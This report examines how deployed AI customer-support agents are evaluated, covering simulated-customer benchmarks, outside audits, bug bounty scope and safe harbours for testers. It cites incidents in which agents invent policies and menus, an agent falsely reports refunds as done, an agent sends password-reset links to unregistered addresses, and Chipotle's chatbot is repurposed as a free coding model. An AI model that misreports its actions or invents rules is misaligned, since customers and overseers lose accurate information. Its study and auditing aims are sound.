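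Auditing accuracy can catch errors that the customer never notices. T-Tech's expert reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.6%). Auditing an agent that can act requires more than reading the conversation. A participant in the thread about returning customers recommended comparing each promised refund with the billing system and flagging any case where the agent reported success but the record hadn't changed. This check would have exposed Fin's false promises in 2024 without a language-model judge.

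The time until a person answers matters most to customers whom the agent can't help, and it is easy to report misleadingly. If the 150 Tern customers who reached a person waited two days on average, Tern could truthfully publish that average. It would leave out the 150 who never got a reply, because they have no waiting time to include. A more honest measure would be the share of all 300 who heard from a person within, say, three days of needing one. For Tern, that share could be at most 50%.

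## What user tests and formal evaluation each detect

A company can see from its list of open cases how long customers wait for a person, but a benchmark can't measure this because the company it simulates has no staff. In the table, "pre-launch simulation" means a company's own tests with past conversations or simulated customers, and "live monitoring" means its checks after release.

| Failure | Benchmark | Pre-launch simulation | Live monitoring | User test |
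|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented policy | If it grades the agent's words | If a judge compares replies with sources | If someone checks live replies | Yes, once someone checks the claim |
| Invented menu | No | If a tester opens the app | If complaints about it reach staff | Yes, at once |
| Dead end | Rarely | If a judge considers the customer's outcome | Yes, if staff read unsolved cases | Yes |
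| Unanswered queue | No | No | Yes, easily | Yes, after a long wait |
| Missing authorisation check | Not with imitation tools | Yes, with the real software | Yes, with the right alarm | Yes, if the request needs the check |
| Refund the customer wasn't owed | Yes | Yes | If staff audit refunds | Rarely reported |
| Silent error in a record | Yes | Yes | If staff audit records | Rarely noticed |

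The makers of a benchmark write all of its rules, so they know the right answer to every question. But Cursor's limit on simultaneous use was unwritten, so a test built from its published pages would have either left out the limit or marked the wrong answer as correct. A judge comparing replies with sources would probably have flagged the chatbot's one-device rule, unless it found similar advice in old support conversations. The customer who was told the rule learned that it was false only after posting it publicly.

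Someone has to open the current app to detect that a chatbot has invented a menu. Customers do this when they try to use the menu, without meaning to test the chatbot. A company could have a tester follow the chatbot's instructions before each release, but it would have to repeat the test whenever the app changed.

Benchmarks score chatbots on whether they follow the policy, so they easily miss conversations in which the chatbot follows it but leaves the customer stuck. The company has these conversations in its logs, but staff must read them to see the problem.

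Unanswered cases are the easiest of these failures for a company to find, since it only has to sort its open cases by age. Nick Vecchioni waited a month and still couldn't tell whether his case had reached the queue. A company that leaves such cases open can probably detect them already, so a published complaint may help more by embarrassing the company than by informing it.

Simulated tools hide a missing authorisation check, and they also tend to work more reliably than real ones. *When Simulation Lies* lists 22 kinds of disturbance that clean test environments leave out, all based on documented faults. These disturbances include users' typing errors, badly set time limits and two tools with the same name.

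Even a sound test of a model may not describe the product built on it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that the scores researchers get through a model's API don't reliably carry over to the public chatbot. The difference could well be larger for a support agent.

### Errors that customers don't report

A customer who gets a refund she wasn't owed has little reason to complain. There seem to be no published figures on how often customers report such errors, but if they report them even moderately less often than errors that hurt them, a company that relies on complaints would misjudge how often its chatbot makes each kind.

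Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 100 refunds and wrongly grants another 100. If 40% of the customers wrongly refused complain and 2% of those wrongly refunded report the mistake, the company hears about 40 wrong refusals and two wrong refunds. It would conclude that the agent is far too strict, although the agent makes both errors equally often. If the company then loosened the refund rule, it would lose money without making the agent more accurate.

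A benchmark that checks the final records catches both errors. It also catches errors that harm customers without their noticing, such as a wrong loyalty balance.

Benchmarks can also compare models fairly, because every model gets the same tasks. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated their business tasks, the rankings of the sixteen systems agreed closely between runs, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. But the eight best systems scored within three percentage points of each other in the main run, and systems that close sometimes swapped places. A single run could therefore separate strong systems from weak ones, but it could not reliably rank systems with similar scores.

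Published user tests can't provide such a comparison. Cursor's customers and Meta's ask different things, and nobody knows how many conversations went well.

### How well simulated customers stand in for real ones

A benchmark's success rate measures how often an agent succeeds with simulated customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested whether that rate also holds with people by having 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's 165 shop and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time. It also attempted the same tasks with 31 different language models as the customer, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%.

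The simulated customers were easier to serve. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also volunteered more details at once and complained less when something went wrong. With four models trained specifically to imitate users or humans, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following their instructions rather than to greater realism.

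The people also disagreed with the scoring program. Of the conversations it passed, they judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes, and of those it marked as failures, they judged 71% to be successes. Some of these disagreements must come from scoring errors, since many of the original answer keys were wrong. Others may be the customers' mistakes, because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record.

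How much a simulation misleads also depends on who the real customers are. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 of the shop tasks with a GPT-4o agent. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent never solved in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it always solved. This selection set the average success rate in those runs at 50%.

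| Real customers | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% |

The simulated average was about right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among African American Vernacular English speakers over 55, the agent's success rate was only 33.4%, though this group had just 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

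Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulations understate success on the hardest tasks. The agent solved 30.8% of the tasks in the "never solved" group when the customers were people in the US. Part of this improvement may be chance. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing it five times in a row, so the agent would probably have solved some of these tasks in a sixth run with the same simulated customer. This problem doesn't affect the difference between dialects, because both groups of speakers drew on the same tasks.

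Testing with simulated customers can also lead developers to focus on the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures in the first group but only 24% in the second. People misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it more often than simulated customers did. A team that studied only simulated failures would spend too little effort on helping customers who make these mistakes.

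One remedy is to make the simulated customers more like real ones. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations with a chatbot to build 7,275 profiles of how people write. A language model compared simulated conversations with real ones on traits such as patience and phrasing, and judged that they matched 45.3% of the time with the profiles and 24.2% without. In τ-bench, the profiles lowered the agent's average success rate from 48.3% to 45.1% on the airline tasks and from 68.4% to 64.9% on the retail tasks. In one case, a simulated customer with a terse profile didn't say which reservations to cancel, and the agent cancelled four instead of two.

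No people took part in that τ-bench experiment, so it can't show whether the lower rates were closer to those with real users. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several simulation methods with people, using 483 conversations in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each simulated success rate was from 61%. CUE, the paper's own method, also draws on real conversations. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for profiles taken from the people who did the tasks.

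| Model playing the customer | No profile | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 43 / 35 | 35 / 32 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 11 / 5 | 9 / 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 32 / 31 | 12 / 12 |

Giving simulated customers profiles often made the estimate worse, even when it made their messages more natural. A simulated customer can copy a person's spelling and still give up too soon or agree too readily. Companies should therefore check whether a simulation predicts success with real people, not just whether it sounds like them.

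Simulations do better at ranking agents than at predicting their success rates. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), Dou, Galley and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which nine models tutored 107 people in mathematics or helped them write documents. When the simulations used detailed user profiles, the correlation between their ratings and people's rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as using people. But a simulation that added 14 points to every agent's score would still rank the agents correctly while overstating every score. Tutoring is also rather different from customer-support tasks such as disputing an invoice.

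Customers who lose interest are especially hard to simulate. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 real conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and its customers. Chen gave a language model the beginning of a conversation, asked it for the customer's next message, and compared that with the real one. Among customers who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. Telling the model it could be uninterested or impatient hardly helped it distinguish these customers from the buyers.

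Support customers usually want a solution more than sales customers want a purchase, so the error may be smaller in support. It still matters there, because customers who leave silently can wrongly count as satisfied in a resolution rate.

Simulated customers usually make a support agent look better than it is, but the size of the error depends on the task, the customer and the model playing the customer. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulations for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A company can also test on live traffic, as Nubank did with five support agents in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*.

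### Systematic tests from outside

No consumer organisation or research group seems to have published a systematic test of the live support agents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or Cursor. The closest examples are tests of other companies' support or general chatbots.

The British consumer organisation Which? put 40 everyday questions to six general AI assistants. According to The Star's *'Glaring errors'* (2026), Perplexity scored highest with 72% correct, ChatGPT scored 65%, and Meta AI scored lowest with 54%. With only 40 questions, the differences among the top five are too small to rank them reliably. Customer-support chatbots could make similar errors. For example, Which? found that Meta AI and Google's AI summaries told people they could leave any broadband contract without penalty if the speed fell short, but not every provider has signed the voluntary code that allows this.

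Which? has also tested online chat at British retailers, where customers may reach an employee or a virtual assistant. John Lewis told Which? that nobody had reported any issues in the past month, but apologised for the problems the test had found. The lack of complaints evidently didn't mean that the chat worked well.

Academic researchers have also audited live support chatbots. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* cites a 2025 case study of Amazon's customer-service chatbot, in which Harvey and colleagues identified problems in making such audits valid. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites security audits of ready-made chatbots used on more than 10,000 websites, many of them for customer service. The paper itself studies a chatbot whose operator has secretly told it to steer customers against their interests. The operator is unlikely to count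 that as a failure in its own tests, so outsiders have to find it.

In March 2026, Lowe and Zimeta submitted *Which? response to Ofcom Invitation to Contribute on the use of AI* to a project by the British communications regulator on how AI affects telecoms customers, including through chatbots such as Vodafone's.

### A monthly test of live support agents

A small research group could do the missing study without access to any company's systems. For each company, the researchers would write 72 harmless questions with answers they can verify on its current help pages or in its app, such as how long a customer has to request a refund or where to download an invoice. A few should be about a plausible feature that the product lacks, since features that a chatbot invents are hard to find in other ways. The researchers would save the relevant pages and decide beforehand what counts as a failure.

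They would ask each question six times a month, in fresh sessions, for a total of 432 conversations per company. This number comes from the standard formula for telling two failure rates apart, here 5% and 10%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 432

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Larger differences need far fewer conversations.

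| Failure rates to tell apart | Conversations per company |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 73 |
| 5% and 15% | 138 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 |
| 5% and 10%, for every pair among four companies | 666 |

The figure in the last row is higher because comparing four companies means six pairwise comparisons, which need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. At five minutes each, 432 conversations take 36 hours per company. A group without that much time could ask each question twice a month. It would probably notice a jump from 5% to 15% within a month, and could tell 5% from 10% after three months of results, if the rates stayed steady.

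The result would apply only to these 72 questions. To cover a wider range, the researchers would do better to write more questions than to repeat the old ones.

Comparing companies would be harder than comparing models in a benchmark, because their chatbots can't all be given the same questions. A question about Instagram passwords, for example, doesn't apply to Cursor. The researchers could match questions by topic and by how hard the answer is to find, but a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10% might still come from the questions. Monthly changes at one company would be more reliable evidence, especially if graders didn't know which month each reply came from.

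The researchers should publish every transcript, but a company could then fix only the articles that the questions cover. To limit this, the researchers could keep a third of the questions secret and replace those questions once they are published. They would also have to recheck every answer monthly, since a product change can make a correct answer wrong.

A copy of the agent is a poor choice here because outsiders don't have the company's instructions, search system or customer records. Sending the questions to a copy by program would be faster, but *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that a copy may not behave like the real chatbot, and advises auditors to compare the two by hand, at least on a small scale.

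Harmless questions also leave the riskiest tools untouched, so the company itself would still have to test refunds and password resets.

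## Reporting a failure, and the rules for testing a live agent

Suppose the support agent at Tern, the imaginary transcription company, tells a monthly subscriber that her unused minutes roll over, and she then finds a help page that contradicts this. She can tell the agent, email the company, apply for a bug bounty if Tern offers one, submit the case to an incident database, or publish it.

A customer loses nothing by telling the agent that it failed, and she may get her case escalated. This seldom helps the next customer, because the agent's apology usually has no effect outside that conversation. But it can make the company's resolution rate more accurate if the company would have counted her silence as a success.

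### What the bug bounties cover

Bug bounties exclude most of what ordinary customers find. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. The policies mentioned hallucinations seven times, six of them as an exclusion. They mentioned unauthorised access to data nine times, and the companies accepted reports of it in every case.

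The usual reasons for excluding hallucinations are that they have no clear effect on security, that staff can't reproduce them reliably, and that engineers can't patch them. The last reason is weaker for a support agent than for a general chatbot, because the company can often correct an invented answer by adding a help article.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't mention support agents in their bounty rules, so the table applies their general wording.

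| Finding | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented policy or feature | Only if it leads directly to harm | No | No |
| Failed escalation | Only if it leads directly to harm | No | No |
| Agent persuaded to swear | No | No | No |
| Agent exposes another customer's data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's policy on security vulnerabilities excludes hallucinations (OpenAI, 2025). In March 2026 the company opened a separate bounty for safety problems that aren't security flaws. It accepts reports of an AI agent taking a harmful action if the harm is plausible and material (OpenAI, 2026). It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. An invented refund deadline that made customers miss the real one might qualify, but the menu that Tiernan Ray couldn't find almost certainly wouldn't.

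If a report describes an attacker's text taking control of someone else's agent, the attack must work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though the attacker could keep trying.

Since May 2026 Anthropic's bounty rules have excluded hallucinations and other problems with a model's responses, but they give an email address for safety concerns. They also list "account takeovers" among the findings that earn no reward, which, read literally, would exclude a fault like the one at Instagram. Anthropic probably means to exclude only cases where researchers break into real accounts, since the same line mentions brute-force attacks on other people's accounts, but the rule could be clearer.

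Meta pays only for bugs that create a security or privacy risk. It closes reports of general software bugs and social engineering as invalid, so the wording of a report could matter. The Instagram fault, for example, could be reported as "I talked the chatbot into sending me a reset link", which sounds like social engineering, or as "The reset function accepts an address that isn't on the account", which describes a security flaw.

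Even a serious flaw in a support agent may leave no public record. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to flaws in software it distributes and not to flaws on its own servers, where a support agent runs.

### Incident databases

An incident database can preserve a record of a failure after the company has fixed it. Journalists, users and researchers submit cases to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review each one by hand. Its entry on Cursor's agent, Sam, names the companies allegedly responsible and the groups allegedly harmed, and includes a date and a press report. The entry doesn't oblige Cursor to reply or fix anything.

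Most submissions need a published report as evidence, which a customer with only a private email from support doesn't have. The database makes an exception for "variants", which have the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as an incident it already lists. Another customer who received Sam's one-device rule could submit the email without a published report. If enough customers did this, the database might show whether Sam gave the answer once or repeatedly.

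### Where testing becomes misuse

Asking a support agent an odd question by hand, from one's own account, is close to ordinary use. Automating the questions is riskier, mainly because of the volume. The study proposed earlier involves 432 conversations a month, or about 14 a day, and a program could send that many in a second. Anthropic's research rules forbid tools that generate substantial traffic, and Meta requires automated tests to use test accounts.

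Using another person's account is much more serious, even with good intentions. Meta's bounty *Terms & conditions* require the owner's written consent. A tester could have demonstrated the Instagram fault with her own test account by asking the agent to send a reset link to an email address not registered on that account.

A test can also produce money or services the tester isn't entitled to. If an agent grants her a refund she isn't owed, she has proved the flaw and should report it and offer to return the money. Anthropic's rules allow only as much exploitation as the proof requires, and someone who keeps the refund or asks for more is no longer just testing.

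People who break a company's terms are most likely to be penalized by losing their account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much adversarial testing, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI and Anthropic had suspended. A customer who tests the support agent could lose a subscription she needs for work.

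In the United States the main computer-misuse law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the authorisation allows. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also lets companies sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted material. Longpre and colleagues point out that when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

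A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who follow agreed rules. Under its safe harbour, Meta treats security testing that follows its rules as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waives any conflicting terms of service. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research. Each company reserves the sole right to decide whether a tester has complied.

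A company can't promise a tester immunity from prosecution. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The department defines such research as work that aims to find or fix a security flaw and is designed to avoid harm.

These protections leave out the most harmless tests. Meta's written promise covers a researcher who looks for a way into the password-reset function, but not a customer who checks whether the agent invents refund rules, because that isn't security research. The customer's practical risk is probably very small, since no company seems to have sued anyone just for asking its support agent odd questions.

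### The Chipotle chatbot

In March 2026 Nishant Hooda shared a LinkedIn post showing Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-service chatbot, answering programming questions. Hooda had a commercial reason to publicise a failure, because he runs Docket, which CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) lists as a supplier of tools for testing such agents. CX Foundation also reported that Chipotle had since stopped Pepper from having irrelevant conversations, but it didn't quote the company.

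Without a statement from Chipotle, the screenshots remain unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether the company disputed them. Wolfe writes in *This AI Coding Tool Runs on Burritos* that company representatives called the first reports "misinformation", but names no source. Neither CX Foundation nor Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* mentions a denial.

A developer, Maksim Soltan, later worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with the server behind it and built a program that let other software use the chatbot as a free language model. Rob Dezendorf connected it to OpenCode, an open-source programming tool, and called the result ChipotlAI Max. According to Gizmodo, Chipotle quickly changed its system to block this.

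Working software is better evidence than a screenshot because other people can run it. ChipotlAI Max is therefore good evidence that Pepper's server could write code around early June, but it can't show that a particular screenshot from March was genuine. If Chipotle did restrict Pepper in March, the restriction evidently didn't cover every route to the server.

Lawyers told Gizmodo that a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was highly unlikely, because Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, was free and open to the public. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, compared the project to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco. Chipotle's terms are a more likely basis for a claim, since they forbid altering its services except as needed for the services' intended purpose. Yafit Lev-Aretz, a law professor at Baruch College, doubted that the company could easily prove damages.

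She saw more danger in Dezendorf's instructions for doing the same to the chatbots of other companies, including Lowe's and Expedia. The instructions could help establish intent, and they gave more companies a reason to sue. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project was "definitely not legal". Chipotle had not sued him by early June.

One programming question would have been enough to show that Pepper lacked limits. Routing a programmer's daily work through it benefited the programmer at Chipotle's expense, and publishing the software invited thousands of others to do the same. The case is still hard to judge because the misuse seems to have made Chipotle close the route to the server, which the posts in March did not. A private report with a short demonstration might also have worked, but nobody seems to have tried one.

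### Legal protection and coordinated reporting

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue people for good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't suspend their accounts for that research, and would offer a transparent appeals process if it did so by mistake. Both would cover research into any unwanted AI behaviour, not just security flaws. In return, researchers would respect other people's privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

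Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre put the proposal to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024). In 2025, Longpre and others also called for standard report forms and a way to pass reports to every company that a flaw affects. This could help with support agents, because a customer of Anthropic who finds a fault in Fin's shared software has no obvious way to warn the other companies that use it.

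One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what a person did, judged afterwards, so a thief who used or sold stolen access wouldn't qualify. This answers the legal worry well, but protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is harder, because a company may have to decide whether to suspend someone before it knows what they intend. They suggest that universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, but that wouldn't help a customer who finds a flaw while trying to get a refund.

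Publishing a flaw before the company repairs it can also help attackers, so the 90-day delay is reasonable for a flaw like the Instagram fault. It makes much less sense when a chatbot invents an answer, since nobody can use a false refund policy to break into an account, and customers who rely on the policy need to know immediately.

Companies also worry about spam, and AI has made plausible reports easy to write. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and may close AI-generated reports that are false or theoretical. Requiring a proof of concept works for a flaw that appears every time. A customer who got a wrong answer from a support agent in three of 20 conversations can't give steps that always reproduce it, but she can send all 20 transcripts. A company that accepted such reports would still need staff to separate real errors from complaints about its policies.

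Companies have only partly adopted these protections. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard promise for AI testing, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It is unclear how many companies have adopted it. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy leaves the field for this protection blank, which suggests but doesn't prove that Anthropic hadn't adopted it then.

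Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that companies not be the sole judges of good faith. Anthropic and Meta have not accepted this. HackerOne's safe harbour for ordinary security research offers an alternative, in which the company and the researcher look to common security practice when they disagree.

### Does publicity get failures fixed?

Several companies have confirmed changes after customers made a failure public. Cursor apologised and began labelling AI replies, and DPD switched off the AI in its chat. The Australian supermarket Woolworths removed the script that made its agent, Olive, talk about its mother, after Reddit users reported it. On Hacker News, an Anthropic employee promised refunds to customers affected by the HERMES.md billing fault, after support had reportedly refused one of them a refund.

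Publicizing a failure doesn't always get it fixed. In early March 2026 a user posted that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, would do tasks unrelated to shopping. Later that month an analyst, Ian Jacobs, could still get it off topic, according to CX Foundation. New York's MyCity chatbot remained available for more than a year after The Markup showed that it gave illegal advice.

Private reports can work too. In late December 2024 the security researcher Sandeep Hodkasia told Meta that changing an identifying number in Meta AI could bring up another person's prompts and answers. Meta fixed the flaw on 24 January and paid him $10,000, TechRadar reported. The flaw was a missing authorisation check, much like the one at Instagram, but Hodkasia could report it to a security team and claim a bounty.

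Comparing these outcomes can't show whether private reports or public complaints work more often, because companies rarely announce what they fixed after a private report, and public complaints that achieve nothing are soon forgotten. But some companies responded so quickly to public complaints that publicity was probably the cause. Cursor corrected Sam's answer about three hours after customers began discussing it, while Nick Vecchioni's private messages to Anthropic had received no human reply in 32 days.

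Publicity may also be the only way a customer can press a company to fix an invented answer or a dead end, since the bounties exclude nearly all such cases. It seems to work best when the fix is easy. A company can add a label, delete a script or switch off a chatbot within a day, but it can't hire and train enough people to clear a queue that quickly.

Going public works better for customers whose complaint is funny, or who know where a company's engineers read. BrokenToasterOven reached the right audience without being famous, by posting in a Reddit forum full of Cursor's customers. A Facebook user locked out of her account has no comparable forum, and is one of millions with similar complaints. Someone whose dispute involves medical files or bank statements may not be able to publish her evidence.
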